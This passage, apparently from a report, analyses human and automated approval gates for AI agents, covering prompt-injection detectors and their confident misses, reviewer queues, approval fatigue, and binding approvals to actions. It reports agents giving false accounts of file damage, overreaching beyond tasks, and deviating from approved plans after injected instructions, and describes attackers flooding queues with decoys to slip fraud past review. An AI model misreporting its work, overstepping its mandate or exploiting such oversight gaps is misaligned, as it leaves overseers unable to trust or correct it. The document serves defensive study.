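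Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a system that may decline to classify a case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes it out for two classes. If a wrong answer costs 1, declining costs c (less than 0.5) and p is the probability of an attack, the gate should:

allow if p < c

escalate if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c

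block if p > 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the gate acts without escalating when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8. It blocks at both p = 0.88 and p = 0.96, so a more precise estimate within that range wouldn't change the decision.

In security, a missed attack and a wrongful refusal rarely cost the same. If they cost L and B respectively, and a review costs c, the same reasoning puts the lower threshold at c/L and the upper one at 1 − c/B. For a $100,000 payment, where a review costs $3 and a wrongful refusal costs $200, the gate should escalate if the probability of an attack is between 0.003% and 98.5%.

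The rule implicitly assumes that the detector's estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people rarely have in practice, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. The rule also implicitly assumes that the reviewer is right, since it assigns a fixed penalty to each escalated case and none to the reviewer's mistakes.

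Which payments are worth escalating depends heavily on the second premise. Suppose the reviewer stops only half of attacks and wrongly refuses 1% of honest payments, as in the break-even examples. If a $100,000 payment has a 1% chance of being hostile, blocking it costs $198 on average. Sending it to this reviewer costs about $505, of which $500 is the expected loss from missed attacks. A payment of this size is now worth escalating only if its chance of being hostile is between about 0.01% and 0.4%, compared with 0.003% to 98.5% before.

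About 8% of the payments the detector flags are hostile. With the same reviewer, the firm should allow flagged payments below about $120, send those between $120 and about $4,300 for review, and block anything larger. A blocked payment is held until someone has phoned the supplier, so the largest payments get a slower and more thorough check than a reviewer's quick look.

### The eBay test

In an October 2026 study at eBay, Lan and colleagues tested escalation with imperfect detectors and an imperfect reviewer. They used 47,611 test inputs from four public collections, of which 41,981 were prompt injections and 5,630 were honest inputs. Four detectors scored them: the decision model Jev, two sizes of the Prompt Guard 2 classifier, and GPT-5.5 acting as a judge. GPT-5.5 was also the reviewer for the other three detectors, each of which escalated its least certain cases, those with scores nearest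 0.5, and classified the rest itself.

The last two columns of the table describe each gate at the lowest escalation rate that brought the whole system's misses down to 1%. Where a cell has two figures, the second is after rescaling.

| Detector | AUROC | Calibration error | Average score of missed attacks | Inputs escalated | Honest inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.871 | 0.541 | 0.163 | 92.6% | 45.8% |
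| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.757 | 0.821, then 0.571 | 0.011, then 0.287 | 91.9% | 40.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.714 | 0.801, then 0.607 | 0.017, then 0.234 | 92.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.5 judge | 0.897 | 0.221, then 0.269 | 0.059, then 0.131 | (reviewer) | (reviewer) |

All three gates had to escalate more than 91.8% of inputs. Lan and colleagues found these rates by examining the test results afterwards, so an operator could not have chosen the settings in advance.

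Most of the wrongful blocks came from the reviewer, GPT-5.5. Lan and colleagues had set its threshold to put avoiding misses first, and on the data they used to set it, the reviewer missed no attacks but blocked 98.6% of honest inputs. Escalating a case to such a reviewer is almost the same as refusing it. A more balanced threshold would have blocked fewer honest inputs but missed more attacks, and the system might never have got its rate of missed attacks down to 1%.

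### Why rescaling the scores did not help

Lan and colleagues adjusted the classifiers' scores by temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence. This method converts each score to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of an attack), divides by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. If T is 5, a score of 1% becomes about 29% and a score of 0.1% becomes about 20%.

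Temperature scaling made the scores less extreme, and for both classifiers they matched the observed frequencies better. But it preserves the order of the inputs and never moves a score across 50%. The larger Prompt Guard therefore missed the same 39,119 attacks at the 50% threshold before and after rescaling, and escalating its least certain inputs sent the same ones to the reviewer. If the operator had escalated every score between fixed thresholds of, say, 10% and 90%, rescaling would have increased the number of escalations, but moving the thresholds could have done the same.

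The deeper problem is that the classifier gave most of the attacks it missed very low scores. The missed attacks averaged 1.1% before rescaling, so at least 89% of them scored below 10%. A gate that escalated only scores between 10% and 90% would have passed those attacks without human review.

*Confidently Wrong* reports the same pattern for three classifiers, including both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of honest direct prompts. The classifiers missed 69%, 69% and 97% of instructions that were hidden in documents and diverted the model without harmful wording. On average, they were more than 99% confident that the missed instructions were safe. Many of the hidden instructions worked when the researcher tried them, along with hidden scams and misinformation, on two small open models. The two larger classifiers had missed between 53% and 68% of the successful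 attacks. Both studies took their hidden instructions from the same collection, BIPIA, so their results are not independent evidence.

Ordinary calibration checks can hide this failure. In one test, the larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over the attacks alone. If a detector confidently misses m attacks among N inputs, those misses add at most m/N to the overall error. One confident miss among the payments assistant's 10,000 actions would add at most 0.0001, too little to notice.

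*Confidently Wrong* also describes a detector that ranks attacks well but has a badly placed threshold. The detector, a small language model used as a judge, had an AUROC of 0.909 on the diverting instructions but missed 80.5% of them at the threshold set on direct prompts. An operator with examples of such attacks could correct this by lowering the threshold. The larger Prompt Guard had an AUROC of only 0.625 on the same attacks, so lowering its threshold would mostly add false alarms.

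A person can review an attack that the detector confidently misses only if the gate escalates some cases for reasons other than their score, for example by picking them at random. Reviewing a random 1% of the payments desk's roughly 9,900 unflagged payments, at 35 seconds each, would take about an hour a day but would include the day's one missed attack only once in a hundred days on average. Random review is therefore better for estimating how much the detector misses than for stopping attacks.

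The gate could also escalate according to what the action would do. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules to rate an action's risk. It warns against relying on a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent, because that content could lead the model to rate the action as low-risk.

### Why 92% is not a forecast

Attacks made up 88% of eBay's test inputs, which alone raises the escalation rate. The larger Prompt Guard scored 39,119 attacks below 0.5. To reduce misses to 1% of all attacks, the gate had to escalate at least 38,700 of those, or 81% of all inputs, before counting any benign ones.

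When attacks are rare, the escalation rate depends almost entirely on how many honest inputs look uncertain. Lan and colleagues don't report the escalation rate for honest inputs separately, but their totals imply that the larger Prompt Guard escalated between 31% and 90% of them at the 1% setting. Routine traffic, with fewer difficult inputs, might need much less review.

The study's illustrative costs are just as sensitive to the mix of attacks and honest inputs. Lan and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to a wrongful block, 100 to a missed attack and 0.5 to a review, and the three systems cost between 1.35 and 1.39 per input. Blocking everything would have cost 0.12, because 12% of the inputs were honest. If 0.1% of the inputs were attacks, allowing everything would cost 0.1 per input, while reviewing 92% of them would cost at least 0.46. At these costs, escalating this many inputs isn't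 worthwhile with either mix.

### From escalation rate to working hours

Suppose that a person replaces GPT-5.5 as the reviewer and spends 35 seconds on each case. The payments desk's workload is then

reviewer-hours a day = actions a day × share escalated × 35 / 3,600

Reviewing only the detector's 109 alarms takes about an hour at an assumed 35 seconds each, which is enough time to read a payment but not to phone a supplier. At the same speed, reviewing 5% of the 10,000 actions takes about 5 hours, and reviewing 92% takes about 89, which would keep eleven people busy for an eight-hour shift without a break. At five minutes a case, even the 5% rate takes 42 hours.

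A detector's accuracy may be a poor predictor of how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The comparison concerns reliability rather than attacks, but the same difference in review rates would add more than nine reviewer-hours a day on the payments desk.

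The largest developers have people examine only a tiny fraction of what their own agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' published figures. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 internal transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them after automated filtering. OpenAI's reporting implies that it escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs. These reviews happen after the agents have acted, so they don't delay them. At ten minutes a transcript, reading everything Anthropic's monitors flag would take more than 400 people working full time.

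An operator can also reduce the number of approval requests. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into those an agent may take alone, those it may take while an operator is notified, and those that need approval. Notification creates no queue, but it can't stop an irreversible action. AWS also allows a reviewer to approve a routine operation once and let later repeats through, provided that the permission is revocable and limited to a specific command or resource.

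### How waiting grows

A reviewer with enough hours in the day can still keep people waiting, because cases don't arrive at convenient intervals. If u is the share of the reviewer's time that is taken up by cases, the simplest queueing model gives

mean wait = u / (1 − u) × handling time

| Share of time busy | Mean wait at 35 seconds a case |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
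| 90% | 5 minutes 15 seconds |
| 95% | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 58 minutes |

The wait doesn't include the 35 seconds of review. In the model, a single reviewer takes cases in order, and cases arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Handling times vary randomly around their average, with many short ones and a few long ones, and every case stays in the queue until it is reviewed. If every case took exactly 35 seconds, the mean wait would be half as long. Once u reaches 100%, the queue has no stable average length and keeps growing.

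If the desk escalates 5% of its actions over an eight-hour day, one reviewer is busy 61% of the time and cases wait 54 seconds on average. If it escalates 7.4%, or about 50% more cases, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is almost six times as long. When two reviewers share one queue and are each busy 90% of the time, the average wait is about 2.5 minutes, less than half the wait with one equally busy reviewer.

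An extra case also delays the cases behind it. When one reviewer is busy half the time, each additional case adds about 1 minute 45 seconds of waiting, counting its own wait and everyone else's. When the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, it adds about 58 minutes. If a minute's delay costs the firm 10 cents, that waiting costs 18 cents at the lower workload and almost $6 at the higher one. The cost of a review in the break-even rule therefore depends on how many other cases the firm escalates.

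Fixed thresholds ignore how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied this problem for social platforms, where the numbers of posts and available reviewers vary over time. Their rule sends a post to the queue only if the weighted expected loss from leaving the decision to the machine exceeds the estimated delay the post would cause, based on the number of similar posts already waiting. A borderline post might therefore get a review on a quiet morning but not on a busy evening.

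Lykouris and Weng proved that, as posts remain in view for longer, their rule's losses grow much more slowly than those of a system that relies only on the machine or only on people. They also found that a good rule must account for how uncertain a case is, because a post with an unremarkable average score may belong to a group that varies widely. But, like Chow in his second premise, they assume that reviewers are always right. A payments desk also differs from a platform in that a held payment can do no harm until someone releases it, while a doubtful post may stay up as it waits for review.

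### Bursts and floods

Agents often submit requests in batches, which breaks the assumption that arrivals are independent. If the payments assistant submits twenty invoices at once to an idle reviewer, the last one waits 11 minutes and the average wait is 5.5 minutes, even if nothing else arrives all morning. The daily average does not show this, so the desk needs enough reviewers for invoice day, or permission to spread the invoices over several hours.

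An attacker can create a burst deliberately. If 200 suspicious invoices arrive together, they add almost two hours of work for one reviewer and delay honest suppliers. The attacker may want the delay itself or hope that a hurried reviewer will approve the one invoice that matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, in its work on agent traps, anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

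In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated both effects with 125 coding-agent actions, weighted towards difficult cases. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case until reliability reaches 20%. When the gate escalated everything, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% at the best setting, which escalated 64% of actions.

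Turan then hid one malicious action among harmless ones. A gate that escalated 88% of the harmless actions would send the reviewer 44 of every 50, and the malicious action would get through about 40% of the time. If a higher threshold cut the escalation rate to 26%, the attacker would need about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer began to make mistakes. But the higher threshold helps only if the gate still escalates the malicious action.

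These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says, and no human reviewers took part. The exact numbers are therefore of little use for predicting how a real review desk would perform, but the results extend the earlier point that extra cases can make an approver miss more of the important ones.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and level of risk. When the load exceeds that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The paper's recommended warning signs include the age of waiting requests, the time reviewers spend on each one, and the number of planted errors they catch. Pausing agents stops a flood only if those agents are sending the extra requests. If the flood consists of false invoices from outside, the desk could limit how many requests each sender can have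 in the queue, though an attacker with many addresses could get round that.

### Who goes first

When the queue is long, a reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival gives a $100,000 transfer no priority over a $50 refund. Suppose one reviewer is busy 90% of the time and a tenth of the cases get priority. The mean wait for priority cases falls from over 5 minutes to about 35 seconds, while the mean wait for the rest rises only to 5 minutes 46 seconds. If half the cases got priority, the mean wait would be about a minute for those cases and about 9.5 minutes for the rest.

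A sensible order ranks cases by the expected loss that a minute of review would prevent. A $100,000 payment with a 0.1% chance of being hostile has an expected loss of $100, while a $500 payment with an 8% chance has an expected loss of $40. If both take equally long to check, the large payment should come first. If the large payment took five times as long, the order would reverse. Ranking by the detector's score alone would put the small payment first in either case.

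Ranking by expected loss still depends on the detector's probabilities, so a large fraud that is wrongly given a very low probability would end up near the back of the queue. The firm could guard against this by counting related payments as one and giving every payment above a certain size a minimum priority, whatever its score.

### When nobody answers

Every approval queue needs a rule for requests that nobody reviews in time. AWS warns that without one, an agent can wait indefinitely. It recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or a manager, or the system falls back to a safe default, "typically blocking the operation".

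The time limit matters most when reviewers are busy. In the simple queue, about 1 request in 10,000 waits longer than 10 minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time. If the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, about 16% of requests wait that long, or roughly 120 of the desk's 740 escalated payments a day. Fewer would expire if the reviewer skipped requests that had already timed out, but an operator who blocked every expired request would still refuse many legitimate payments only because the desk was short of staff.

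Allowing requests when they expire gives the least protection during an attack, because an attacker can fill the queue deliberately. If requests expire after ten minutes and each review takes 35 seconds, an attacker who could place eighteen decoys ahead of a fraudulent payment would get it through without review, however good the reviewer was.

A single default for all expired requests is therefore a poor choice. For flagged payments, refusing an expired request is worthwhile above about $2,200, the same cut-off as for any other refusal. A smaller payment could go ahead unless the queue is unusually full. During a flood of requests, a waiting request is more likely to be part of an attack, so the cut-off should fall. A hospital's emergency call should go out however full the queue is.

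## Whether human approval catches what machines miss

A short approval queue helps only if the reviewer can tell a bad action from a good one. Operators rely heavily on reviewers. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems used some form of approval while the agent was working.

A person can approve individual actions just before they run, or approve a plan that covers many later actions at once. A specialist can review only the cases that a detector has flagged. An auditor can read the record after the actions have taken effect. Commercial products combine these methods. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and requires a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as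 email. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand a proposed action back to a person, who may change its details before it runs.

Human approval protects the operator only if the approver sees the facts that make an action good or bad, understands them and checks them carefully every time, and if the system then runs the action they approved. On the payments desk, an approver who sees a supplier's name but no account number can't catch an altered account. One who sees the number may not know that it is wrong, or may have stopped reading numbers after forty genuine invoices. If the agent can change the number after approval, even a careful check can't prevent a payment to the wrong account.

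### What the approver sees

Hossain and colleagues, who built the monitor that traces where an agent's files came from, also tested what to show a human approver. In their November 2026 study, 80 unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchases. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen.

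| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Honest requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

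With the short description, volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They had little chance of spotting many of them, because two thirds of the violations were recognisable only from the agent's earlier actions. From the shortest screen to the last, refusals of unsafe requests rose by 31 percentage points and refusals of honest ones by 6, so the volunteers weren't simply refusing more of everything.

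Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last two screens contained the same facts and differed only in arrangement. The final screen put the user's words at the top, stated in one place what the action would do given the agent's earlier steps, and linked to the events that supported that statement. It gave no verdict. Volunteers approved 8.3 points fewer unsafe requests with it than with the log, but after adjustment the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have made no difference. The new arrangement probably saved a few seconds per decision. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

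If the payments desk replaced the shortest screen with the last one, reviewing its 109 alarms a day would take about an hour instead of half an hour. At the volunteers' rates, the approver would stop nearly three more of the nine hostile payments and wrongly refuse about six more honest ones. If a wrongful refusal costs $200, the change pays for itself when the average hostile payment is above about $420, not counting the extra half hour. But the volunteers' rates may not hold at the desk, because half the requests they saw were unsafe, compared with one in twelve for the desk's approver.

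A statement of the action's effect also makes the approver depend on the monitor that produced it. The statements shown to the volunteers were all correct, but in use the monitor will clear some violations by mistake. The screen will then give the approver no sign of them, so both checks will miss them. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether approvers notice deliberately wrong statements in a further study.

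Relying on the agent's own account would be worse. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Some reports described harm or a working attack and also recorded how the agent reacted. In 68% of these, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account. Missing or inadequate human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent run without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do (a few had both problems). For example, a request to run a script displays the script's name but not the instructions inside it. People mostly post about agents that have gone wrong, so these counts show how approval can fail but can't be used to estimate how often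 it does.

Watching the agent work gives a person more facts, but it also demands concentration. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent on web pages with manipulative designs, such as settings that assume the user's consent. Supervision helped avoid more of these designs, but some still worked, and supervising narrowed people's attention and increased their mental effort.

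### Attention over many prompts

Coding agents strain reviewers' attention the most. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

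Users stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in auto mode, which decides in the user's place, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

In a layered defence, human approval matters mainly for the commands the classifier misses. The classifier allowed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of them, about 5% (95% interval roughly 2% to 11%). Adding one of these approvers to the classifier would have cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers stopped a larger share of the commands that the classifier also blocked, 137 of 937, or about 15%.

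A catch rate that low raises the payment size at which review is worth its cost. If a reviewer stops half of all attacks, a $3 review of a payment that the detector has passed is worthwhile above roughly $59,000. If the reviewer stops only 5%, that threshold rises to about $570,000.

The testers also got worse as they went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many actions. But fatigue can't account for most of the misses, because the testers were already missing about 83% at the start. The reviewer in Turan's simulation, by contrast, caught everything at first. Part of the decline may also arise because testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster and so are more likely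 to reach 50. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

There are good reasons to be careful with these figures. Anthropic published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it promotes long unattended runs as a benefit of the product. The planted commands were clear cases, which suits a classifier built to block destructive and irreversible actions. The testers' own code was not at stake, and someone might sensibly approve a command in a disposable environment that they would refuse on a company's server. But being evaluated could also have made the testers more careful than usual.

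Evidence from real use addresses some of these objections. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect approver would do the same if 97% of the commands were fine. More tellingly, about 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

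Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model grader found production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These users had something to lose, but they had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, neither percentage applies to sessions in general.

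Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes changes by hand. A person who spends ten minutes checking one database change could well catch more than a tester on their fifty-first prompt. The experiment didn't include anyone working that way, so it isn't evidence for or against the advice.

### When the right answer depends on what the user wants

The classifier's 89% applies to clear cases. Ji and colleagues independently tested the whole gate on tasks that left the permitted scope vague, and it missed 81.0% of dangerous actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The classifier flagged 31.9% of the safe actions it examined and only 29.7% of the dangerous ones, so its verdicts on these tasks were no better than chance. Since the test was published in April 2026, Anthropic has given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public.

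The classifier has no access to the user's actual intention in such cases. Ji and colleagues had no human approvers, so their result is not evidence that a person would have caught what the classifier missed. One might still expect people to do better here, because a user who approves an action personally knows what they intended.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people on actions that go beyond a request. In August 2026, 113 people who don't work in software supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. The first group, of 34 people, had to approve or refuse every action. For the second group, of 44,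 a language model allowed some actions and left the rest to the participant. The third group, of 35, set rules in advance.

| | Approval of every action | Model review first |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Necessary actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s |

Human approval of every action did slightly better than model review on the raw averages, but Yan didn't test this difference for significance. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval on the difference would run from about 3 points in favour of model review to 14 points in favour of human approval. The true interval is wider because each person made seven decisions.

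This comparison is weak evidence on whether people catch more than machines, though, because people made the final decision in both groups. The model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants. One group answered 18 prompts and the other 10. The group with fewer prompts spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8 but didn't catch more of the overreaching actions, perhaps because 18 prompts are too few to tire anybody.

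Not every approval was a lapse, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not it did harm. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it announce their trip in public. They seem to have been judging whether they would mind the action. An operator may want that from the owner of an account, but an employee enforcing a company's payment policy needs to apply a different test.

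Set side by side, the three studies give very different catch rates.

| Approvers | Bad actions among the prompts | Bad actions stopped | Honest actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | one per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 1 in 2 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 in 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised facts | 1 in 2 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

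People stopped far fewer bad actions in the studies where such actions were rare. Rarity may not be the cause, because the studies also differed in their participants, the wording of the prompts and the work going on around the prompts. If it is the cause, it matters a great deal, because approvers rarely meet an attack in real work, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger when attacks are rare. A detector that sent the approver only flagged cases would then help the approver stay attentive as well as save time. On the payments desk, it would raise the share of hostile payments the approver sees from 0.1% to about 8%.

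### Plans, standing rules and finished work

A system can ask for approval less often by asking users to approve a whole plan instead of each action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action, so they evidently read plans. But they may reject a plan because the design is clumsy or the agent has misunderstood the task, and Anthropic's figure doesn't separate those reasons from danger. To learn whether plan approval catches attacks, someone would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with single commands.

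Another problem with approving plans is that an agent usually writes its plan before it has read all the material it will work on. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in an invoice, the agent may propose a good plan, get it approved, open the invoice and then depart from the plan. Plan approval therefore needs a system that holds the agent to what the person approved. Kodathala and colleagues describe a permission that fixes every detail of an action except those the user has expressly left open within a limit, and that expires after a set time or number of uses. For example, the payments desk could approve up to 20 payments today to suppliers already on its list, each for no more than $5,000.

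Participants in Yan's third group set looser rules. Before the simulated day began, they each chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group stopped 20.1 points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan added some of the third group's members after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

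The "never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but also 11 necessary ones. Under the "ask" rules, participants approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions when prompted. For 56 of the 199, they had said before the session that the assistant should never do such a thing, but they still approved 24 of those. Yan can't tell why this group approved so many actions. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an operator can't use users' confidence to measure protection.

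For files, an operator can instead have a person review the agent's changes after the work is done but before they become final. Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, keeps the changes in a separate layer, where the agent sees them as if they had already been applied. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, altered or deleted, and commits or discards the changes. The agent can't commit them itself. This lets the user judge what the commands did instead of predicting it from their wording.

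Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent spotted the damage in a record of each command's changes and undid it. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold, so a user could still have rejected them but might not have noticed them. On 112 routine tasks, the system interrupted users less often than ordinary prompts did and had the same success rate. It can't undo the reading of a secret, so it asks before the agent opens sensitive files. It can't undo a bank transfer either, but a firm could hold the day's payments and review them as a batch before releasing them.

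### Binding approval to the action that runs

A reviewer's careful decision is wasted if the system then runs something other than what the reviewer approved. For online banking, European payment rules require the code that a customer enters to be tied to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and any change to either makes the code invalid. Without that link, a fraudster who obtained a code for a $50 payment could use it to authorise a $5,000 one.

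Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that applies the same principle to agents. When an agent proposes a transfer, the gateway, on a separate machine, turns the proposal into a standard description containing every detail. It writes the approval screen from this description and puts the agent's own explanation in a box marked as untrusted. It also computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the description that changes if even one digit of the account number does. The user's phone signs the digest with a private key that the agent can't reach. The gateway keeps the original description, and it acts only if

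digest of the stored action = digest the user signed

and the approval is both unused and unexpired. The single-use condition matters because an agent could otherwise make an approved payment twice.

The agent must also be unable to supply the approval itself, so a "yes" typed into its own chat doesn't count. Kodathala and colleagues cite an earlier red-teaming study in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. The person who had requested the reset confirmed it twice, but that person wasn't the owner.

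Many products fall short of this standard. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes (the software that runs agents). They could measure binding, which ties an approval to the exact action the user approved, in eight of them, and in four of those the action could still be changed after approval. None of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. None of the seven in which they could measure request limits capped how many approval requests an agent could send in a single run.

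They also measured how much a trustworthy screen helps, using 15 language models as approvers. When the agent wrote the description, the models caught 30% of attacks. When the gateway wrote it from the actual proposal, they caught 98%, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of an artefact in the test material. No people took part, and the closest result with human approvers shows a much smaller improvement. In Hossain and colleagues' study, replacing the short description with the action's exact details cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 43.3%.

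In these tests, the second device added nothing measurable beyond what a trusted screen on the agent's own machine provided, though it should matter if an attacker controls that machine. The phone also signs the digest without displaying the action, so the user still has to trust the page that displays it. Binding does little against fatigue. An attacker who flooded a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

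A bound action can also have effects that the approval screen didn't show. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft that tested Claude Code with no attacker present, found that checking a command's recorded details doesn't control the command's other effects. YoloFS partly addresses this by holding the resulting changes for review.

### Trained reviewers, second approvers and later audit

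Specialists who review flagged cases should do better than the people in these experiments. They see fewer cases, a larger share of those cases are bad, and they can check information that isn't on the screen. But no published experiment seems to have tested how well security staff or fraud analysts catch dangerous actions planted in an agent's work. Anthropic's testers were professionals, but the company doesn't describe them as security reviewers.

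The closest evidence comes from developers who review code written by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked their decisions on proposed code changes and found that they approved a growing share. The approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot. Among developers who had reviewed at least two agents' work, it rose by between 8.7 and 9.8 points for each of the three agents compared. This suggests that the reviewers changed, and not just one agent's code. But all three agents could have improved over the same months, and the comparison rests on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs. A rising approval rate also doesn't show that more bad code got through.

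An operator can measure how well its own reviewers catch failures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends feeding invented failures and replays of near misses into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. A precise estimate requires many cases. A reviewer who catches 5 of 10 planted cases could have a true catch rate between 19% and 81%, while catching 50 of 100 narrows the range to between 40% and 60%. Planted cases also make bad actions more common in the queue, which may keep reviewers alert. If so, the measured rate would hold only for as long as the operator kept planting cases.

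Two-person approval has even less evidence behind it. The EU requires two people to confirm some biometric matches, but there seems to be no published experiment on two people approving an agent's actions. The arithmetic for two detectors gives a rough estimate. Suppose either approver can refuse a request, and each performs as well as Hossain and colleagues' best screen, which passes 24.2% of unsafe requests and refuses 14.2% of honest ones. If their errors are independent, only 5.9% of unsafe requests get past both, but together they refuse 26% of honest ones. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 15% of unsafe requests get through.

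Two inattentive approvers are little better than one. If two people each stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their errors were independent, they would still let through about 75%. They would probably let through more, because both would look at the same screen and each might rely on the other to read it. A firm would gain more by giving them different information, so that one checks the invoice and the other phones the supplier. It might also want a second approver to prevent one dishonest employee, or an attacker using one employee's account, from releasing a payment alone.

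An auditor who reviews an action later knows more than its approver did, because the action's effects have already appeared. How much this helps depends on whether the harm is reversible. Among the cases of harm and working attacks with a known outcome in Zhong and colleagues' collection, 31% were easy to put right, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved a permanent loss. Users usually noticed at once, but in 10% of cases they found out only later and in 8% they never did, typically because an attacker had quietly copied a password or key. Regular audit could find some of those cases in time to replace the stolen key. It would also let the operator count the bad actions that approvers had let through, which it can't do from the approvers' decisions alone.

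## Attacks of a kind not seen before

A later audit is often the first chance to notice an attack that the earlier checks were not designed to catch. In software security, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has had any time to fix it. By analogy, a zero-day jailbreak is a kind of attack that the defender has not seen and has not trained or tuned any check against. The same attack can therefore be a zero-day for one company and familiar to another.

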